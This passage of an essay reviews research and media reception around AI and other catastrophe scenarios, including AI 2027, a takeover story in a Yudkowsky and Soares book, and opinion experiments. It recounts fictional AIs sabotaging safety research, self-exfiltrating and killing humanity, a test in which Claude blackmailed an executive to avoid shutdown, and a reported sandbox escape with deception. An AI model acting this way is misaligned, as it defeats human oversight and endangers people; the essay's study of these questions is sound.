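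Parents who read the letters rated the bad future as worse, and the good future as better, than parents who read the report did, so the letters made the bad future less acceptable to them. They also rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's, while their ratings of the bad future's likelihood hardly changed. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it cautiously. If it is right, people can find a disaster more repellent and still lose some hope of avoiding it. The result also counts against the idea that adding a hopeful ending keeps readers from despair, since all the parents who read letters had read one.

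Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only people who had read both futures, as they had said they would. This left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the other two, apparently because parents were more likely to give up on the letters. Those who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report, so the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

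### Stories about the reader's own life

Unlike a letter from a fictional stranger, the stories tested in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had the participant as the main character. The researchers' AI system asked people about their lives, invented a plausible way for a crisis to begin for them, and worked out how it would affect them. Participants then wrote the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggested short continuations that they could accept or ignore.

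The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about cuts to science funding. In the story, a shortage of trained specialists made the participant wait 14 months for a medical appointment. The second, with 894 adults, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday services such as payments and navigation. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story by an expert on the same general topic, and the other used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

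The table shows how many standard deviations higher the co-writers scored than each comparison group. "Closeness" means how concrete and personally relevant the risk felt.

| Outcome | Compared with reading the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
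| Policy attitudes, satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the science experiment, attitudes also changed mostly among people who knew little about the subject. This explanation would fit the results for *The Day After*, whose audience had been hearing arguments about nuclear weapons for almost 40 years.

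It is harder to tell from the experiments why the stories worked. The expert's story on science funding, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, differed from the co-written stories in plot and hopeful tone as well as in who wrote it. The system also combined personal details, a chain of causes and the act of writing, which Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test separately. They measured closeness but not probability, so participants may have felt more exposed to a satellite attack without thinking one more likely. As in the letters experiment, people answered questions straight after a single session, so neither study could detect habituation or show whether the effects lasted.

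Participants' comments show some of the problems with a very specific story. The 14-month wait was among the details they praised most often, because it helped them picture the consequences, but also among those they most often rejected as unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants focused so much on their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. About 13 percent of the complaints in the science experiment were of this kind, including one from a participant who thought more about science funding in their own life than about "the overall funding of science".

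## AI catastrophe scenarios: how they were written and received

Evidence about AI scenarios consists mostly of the writers' own accounts, audience figures and news stories. It is thinner than the evidence about *The Day After*, for which researchers questioned the same Americans before and after the film aired. The best-documented AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025.

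### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. His co-author Eli Lifland describes the writing process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them around mid-2024. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

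Lifland says many people had warned of an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The group also hoped a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument would. They deny the text is an exhortation, but they clearly wanted it to move people.

The group drafted the story period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The group says it was not aiming for any particular ending, whereas Kahn's colleagues had picked a war with Brazil and looked for a route to it. Working forwards gives some protection against arguing backwards from a chosen disaster, though the writers already worried about AI takeover and presumably had some idea where the story might go.

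MIRI describes the method as imagining the most plausible next step each time. Lifland points out that a writer who does this will leave out something extraordinary that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, because it is never the most likely event. Yet the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is about 60 percent (1 − 0.97³⁰). The group tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

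Some of the forecasts accompanying the story came after its plot, though a reader could easily assume they all came first. Dean finished most of the computing forecasts early, and they went more or less directly into the plot. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly explained the reasoning behind the existing plot.

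### From coding agents to two endings

The story begins in mid-2025, when AI "agents" can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks, and specialised agents are becoming useful to programmers. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, builds enormous data centres and uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. By early 2027 these systems have almost fully automated coding. China steals the leading system's "weights", the numbers that make it work, which leaves China only a few months behind.

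OpenBrain's systems then take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. Each generation is better at this than the last, and in about a year they progress from automating coding to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The American government becomes more involved as it realises what the company has.

The systems also become harder to supervise. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum describes one of them, Agent-4, as working against its makers while appearing to comply. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. The company carries on, and an employee leaks the warnings to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then vote on whether to slow down, with China close behind.

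In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and the government and the economy come to depend on these systems. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, but neither original was on humanity's side. For two years, life seems fine for most people. In 2030, once the AI can keep itself running without human help, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

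In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and it works. The two countries make a similar deal, but this time the American AI does what people intend.

The authors thought the race ending more likely than the hopeful one. Lifland says they added the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident, and partly to work out what success would require. They tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer to solve the problem, but could not make the international politics believable, so the hopeful ending depends on humanity solving it in a few months.

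The authors were much less sure of some steps than the finished story suggests. They gave Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. In their view, humanity has already lost by the end of 2027, when it can no longer take back control. The mass killing three years later is the most memorable step but one of the least certain. Many of the authors put the chance that an AI in full control would kill all humans at close to 50 percent, and Lifland now puts it lower.

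### A million visitors and a vice-president

A few weeks after *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that the website had received almost a million visitors and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had received 166,000 views. They also appeared on shows as different as the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative Glenn Beck's programme, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland had put the chance of so much attention at only about one in ten.

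Many people learned about the scenario second-hand. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, made a video summary called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Its later interview summary, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the scenario's readership at "millions", including US Vice President JD Vance. The website figure is lower, and it counts visits to a long text that many visitors probably didn't finish.

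There is fairly good evidence that Vance read *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* on 15 May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month, Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest. He didn't name it, so news reports described this as an apparent reference to *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

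A vice-president's discussion of a pause in AI development is evidence that the subject had gained legitimacy. It is weaker evidence that the scenario changed his mind, because American officials had worried about competition with China for years. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also been predicting human-level AI within about five years, so the subject was already becoming respectable.

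Audience figures measure exposure, and at most familiarity. They count a visitor who raised their estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 20 percent the same as one who dismissed the scenario. Lifland believes that many readers came to see rapid AI progress as more likely, which he considers a correction, but he offers no measurements. People who seek out such a text may already have been worried. Gary Marcus read the scenario closely, called it a work of fiction, and objected that readers would fall for the conjunction fallacy.

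The group had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which might have encouraged readers to consider several futures. Lifland was disappointed with the response and thinks the title made people focus on the date.

### How the dates moved

When the authors started writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was roughly 2027. By publication his median was 2028, and 2027 was only the single year he thought most likely. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030.

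A forecast's median year can easily be later than its most likely year. In a reply to an alternative scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a 30 percent chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, any of which might delay AI. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the scenario, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

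Later forecasts used different milestones, which made it harder to follow how the predictions had changed. "Full automation of coding" here means that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a "superhuman AI researcher", a company would do better using that AI and no human researchers than using the best human team and no AI.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
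|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, first draft | AGI | Median around 2027 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI | Median 2028; most likely year 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AGI | Median around 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

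The first big revision came with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Its authors' overall judgements changed less. Kokotajlo pushed his median date for AGI back by two years, and still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and other outlets retold it across Europe. The Croatian headline, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse postponed?"), was phrased as a question. Dnes.bg's Bulgarian headline, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by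 artificial intelligence is postponed"), presented the postponement as fact. However, the expert had revised his timeline for coding and superintelligence. The new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported in Romania. Calling a disaster "postponed" implies that it is still expected, which might make it seem inevitable, but nobody tested how readers interpreted these headlines.

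In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in press coverage. It said several newspapers had compared the year previously given as most likely with new median figures, and had mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. Their reports therefore compared 2027 with the early 2030s, which made a shift of about two years look like four or more.

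The authors accepted part of the blame. They had not displayed their old medians prominently, and their new website showed results based on Lifland's numbers by default. They had mentioned Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote when they published *AI 2027*, but did not add a note about it to the main text until November 2025. Some news stories did give the correct account. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still.

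In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. After earlier updates had lengthened the timelines, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding earlier by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

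On 5 November METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), reports METR's main estimate that scores on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by late 2026 about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI itself.

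Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

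This revived the scenario's date but not its full storyline, in which superintelligence arrives by December 2027. The evidence also has a large gap because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed some of the most important data from the published report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected future instead of a possibility. Climate researchers had similarly treated RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the expected future.

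News outlets had overstated a delay in January, and this time they understated how far the forecast had moved forward. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported that the group had brought its timeline forward by five months, and the summary line of the Chinese story made the same mistake. That figure was how far the estimated speed-up was ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by at least a year, from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027 or earlier.

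Croxton's article *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), in the magazine Defense One, had a headline about superintelligent AI arriving "as soon as next year". The AI Futures Project treats superintelligence as a later milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. But other experts were discussing the possibility of superintelligence arriving within a year, so the headline was not simply a misreading of the project's forecast.

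Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". He had been describing this outcome for years, but this had apparently not numbed him as time among nuclear strategists had calmed Cohn. However, he was calling for a pause and made the statement publicly, so it may not be an accurate measure of his fear.

### A takeover without a timetable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is also a takeover story. A company called Galvanic sets an AI named Sable to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable secretly forms plans of its own, copies itself out of the company, and acquires money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer, leaving the survivors dependent on AI for treatments and labour. Eventually Sable no longer needs them, and humanity dies out.

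Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration and don't expect events to follow it. They argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the events leading to it, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make. They make their case for that ending in the rest of the book. Because the story has no timetable, it avoids the confusion over dates that followed *AI 2027*, but readers also can't check after a year how well it matches events.

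### A scenario of how to avoid catastrophe

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity succeeds. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though plausible enough to aim for. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, check each other's compliance, and use the extra years to learn how to control the technology and spread its power more widely. Life still changes enormously, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs.

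Plan A includes the long delay that its authors had failed to fit believably into *AI 2027*. Because the plan recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will do, the authors could assume more cooperation than they expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander calls the plan "a wish list".

*AI 2040* has the same step-by-step form as *AI 2027*, but each step makes catastrophe easier to avoid, so it is not an escalation scenario. Comparing its readers with readers of *AI 2027* would be a useful experiment. Semafor reported that it drew criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. These critics were disputing the group's view of the danger more than its plan, so a hopeful plot may do little to reassure people who never believed in the danger.

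### The scenario that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced many white-collar workers, who then spend less. In the scenario, the American S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent from its October 2026 peak, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. People keep control of AI throughout, and the economic damage happens because the technology works well.

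OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's opening, which calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points. *Global intelligence crisis takes the market down* (DePorre, 2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

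Bloomberg's wording fits the evidence better. The memo had spread quickly, with over 22 million views on X according to FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026). The shares that fell included those of software and payment companies, which such a crisis would threaten. But City AM notes that investors were already nervous about trade policy and a new AI tool from Anthropic, so it is impossible to know how much of that Monday's fall the memo caused.

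In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic after Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the comparison may be apt in a way Krugman didn't intend. Share prices did fall, but the explanation for the fall also came from commentators.

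Share prices are better evidence of belief than page views in one respect, because traders lose money if they are wrong. Even so, a small change in belief can move a market. If investors expect shares to be worth 38 percent less if the crisis happens, the memo would only have to raise their estimate of its probability by about 2.6 percentage points (0.01/0.38) for prices to fall 1 percent. A trader who thought the memo was nonsense could also have sold on Monday morning because they expected other people to believe it.

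Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It argued that Citrini had ignored basic economics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm evidently thought that enough investors were treating the scenario as a forecast, despite the disclaimer at the top, to justify a reply.

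## Experiments and polls on AI catastrophe messages

Experiments can show more directly than share prices whether a message about AI catastrophe changes what people believe. So far, researchers have mostly tested headlines, articles, short arguments and talks. No known trial has compared people who read a step-by-step AI scenario with people who read a plain argument for the same ending, so the effect of the steps is still unknown.

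### Readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to such a trial. Field emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four texts chosen at random and rated the statements again.

The first text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. In the second, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarised the risks. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

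Only 87 of the 111 continued past the reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. With about 22 people per text, the study was likely to detect a difference between two texts only if it was very large, roughly 0.85 standard deviations. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a scenario persuades better than an argument.

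The texts also differed in author, subject and age, so even a clear difference in results might have come from Russell's reputation or Aschenbrenner's prose. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments on personalised policy stories had a similar weakness.

Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant, when asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Experts may be unusually hard to persuade with a story because many already have firm views and look for evidence.

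But many of them knew little about AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the term better were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Familiarity with the subject may make catastrophe seem more likely, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it.

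A much smaller experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did use a crisis scenario. Its author recruited 42 people through a channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis first may have raised those estimates. If this holds up in a larger sample, an alarming scenario can make people expect leaders to de-escalate, as players in nuclear wargames often did.

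### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI.

The packet contained excerpts from three published articles. One was an overview of catastrophic risks, including AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers. Another was a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology. The third described an experiment by Anthropic in which its Claude model blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The articles contain lists of dangers and short stories, but they don't form a single chain of events leading to catastrophe.

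The results cover 97 people who passed a reading test. The last column shows the range of changes among 718 people who read one of four neutral packets.

| Average on a five-point scale | Before "Doomsday" | After | Change | Change after neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
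| Concern about losing control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence that people became more negative about AI's effect on society, and strong evidence that they lost confidence in testing. They judged the result on loss of control inconclusive.

Concern fell after people read about AI systems escaping control, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged mild claims, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least in the "Doomsday" group. Since Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, this suggests that the "Doomsday" packet made people more worried about losing control than the neutral packets did. However, they tested only the change within the "Doomsday" group, and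 the gap between that group and the closest neutral group was just 0.15 points.

The packet didn't noticeably change how much responsibility people assigned to AI developers or users when something went wrong. This is close to a measure of acceptance, but most of the examples were everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer incorrect information. People also didn't become more likely to expect AI to replace human workers, although Hinton discusses job losses in the news story.

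Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that the packet led people to describe AI in more human terms. But the Bayes factor was 2.67, and they count anything below 3 as inconclusive. A Bayes factor of 2.67 means that the data were 2.67 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

### Short arguments

Plain arguments seem to change people's estimates of the risk from AI only slightly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, run by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again.

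Of the 500 people in the main poll, 65 percent gave the same answer both times, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A trial comparing an argument with a scenario could easily miss a difference of that size. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers asked each person only once, they would need about 5,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

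One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Ratings of how convincing a text is, like those in Field's study, may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds.

In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The reversal is striking, though the polls used different people and AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy". Writers of catastrophe scenarios could test whether listing ways each step might fail has the same effect on their readers.

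### Existential risk and present harms

Some critics of AI catastrophe stories worry less about normalisation than about talk of extinction drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

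The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The question combined likelihood with capability, so these results don't cleanly measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was. In the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

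The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. A minus sign would support the distraction argument.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

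Only the first figure clearly remains statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, is narrowly non-significant. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so there is little sign that existential headlines make individuals care less about present harms.

Institutions could still be distracted. A person can rate every danger as serious, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, distinguishes between individuals and institutions and leaves open whether institutions are distracted. Survey experiments are poorly suited to answering that question, and records of hearings and grants would be more useful.

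In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk ranked last of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who are campaigners, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't show this, because one of the six themes would have to come last even if they all worked. They also suggest that scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth. This is plausible, but they base it on general research and did not test it on the scenario's readers.

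### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The largest change in people's estimates of extinction risk comes from a study with no control group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares presented the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

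Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
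| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about them. The pattern fits the idea that people learn most from their first account of a danger. The fall among experts came from only two people and may not be meaningful.

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. If both directions were equally likely, at least 29 would move up about once in 17,000 times. But people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel they ought to report one, even anonymously. Those who found the talk unconvincing may also have skipped the second survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result.

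The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People heard an argument and a debate, so the study can't show how the book's takeover story would have affected them.

These people did not become more fatalistic in any obvious way. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. The risk question assumed that nobody would restrain AI companies, so a person could answer 95 percent and still believe that governments could prevent the disaster. At least for that evening, support for action rose along with estimates of the risk.

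### Company leaders, dates and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups that tested which messages make the danger from AI seem believable. The groups were held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from AI company leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

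In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real event, the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

The script moved from current problems to the incident and then to future catastrophes, so it resembled a stepwise scenario whose early steps had already happened. A true first step may make later ones easier to believe. But the incident may not explain the whole difference, because Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

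Moving the danger closer in time may have less effect. UC Merced reports a survey experiment from March 2024 in which Anil Menon and a colleague varied how soon participants were told to expect AI that could threaten jobs. Participants who read that breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that they were distant. Losing a job is a very different threat from extinction, but if people react to both in the same way, the date in a title like *AI 2027* may attract attention without adding much fear.

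### How the question changes the answer

A change of one or two percentage points looks small compared with the effect of asking the question differently. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, the median answer was 5 percent when they answered in percentages but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds.

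The odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's announcement, debated whether the examples or the odds had caused the drop. Both could have contributed. Most people feel that extinction is unlikely but have no exact probability in mind, so they have to turn that feeling into a number. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest whole number above zero is 1 percent. After reading about one-in-a-million events, people may take "unlikely" to mean a much smaller number.

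The answer format also affects results. AI Impacts had people answer with a text box, a slider or a set of buttons, and those given buttons gave much lower estimates even before reading an argument. The buttons included "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", which may have made low answers seem more respectable. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, so a move from 1 to 4 percent would have stayed within the lowest range, while a move from 59 to 61 percent would have counted as a rise of 20 points.

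*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each AI researcher one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent when the cause was "future AI advances" and 10 percent when it was human *inability to control* advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so these answers resemble those of the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave the more specific event the higher probability.

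An experiment can still compare groups fairly if everyone answers in the same format, but the size of the effect will depend on that format. If a scenario doubles people's estimates, an estimate of 5 percent rises by five percentage points, while an estimate of 1 in 15 million rises by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. Researchers should therefore report the change both as a ratio and in percentage points.

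### What repeated polls could show

Wording matters just as much when looking for a trend. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60 percent, but they cite polls by different organisations, including a British government department in 2023 and their own foundation in 2025, so the figures don't establish a trend.

Even polls with identical wording are hard to compare if they survey different groups. Kestin and Soares took their statement about extinction as a global priority from a 2023 declaration by AI scientists and company heads. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93 percent of the Harvard audience in March 2026, before the talk. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered rather than from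 changes in opinion over time.

A good series of polls would ask similar samples the same questions about concern, the probability of extinction and support for regulation. Normalisation in each of its five senses should produce a different pattern of answers, but each pattern could also have another cause.

| Sense | Trend that would fit it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | More people can describe how AI might cause a catastrophe | News about real AI incidents |
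| Judged likelihood | Higher estimates for the same event by the same date, or more people who think nobody can prevent it | More capable AI systems |
| Habituation | Worry falls while estimates of the risk hold steady or rise | Daily use of AI without obvious harm |
| Acceptance | Support for limits on dangerous AI falls while estimates of the risk do not | AI becomes more useful, or people worry more about competition with China |
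| Legitimacy | More people see AI extinction as a proper subject for government | Warnings from scientists and company leaders |

Growing support for regulation would be evidence against acceptance but could be consistent with legitimacy. It would be weak evidence about belief in catastrophe, because people have many other reasons to want rules. Participants in the first round of Engagious's focus groups supported six different policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. However, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who saw AI as riskier in 2023 were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions.

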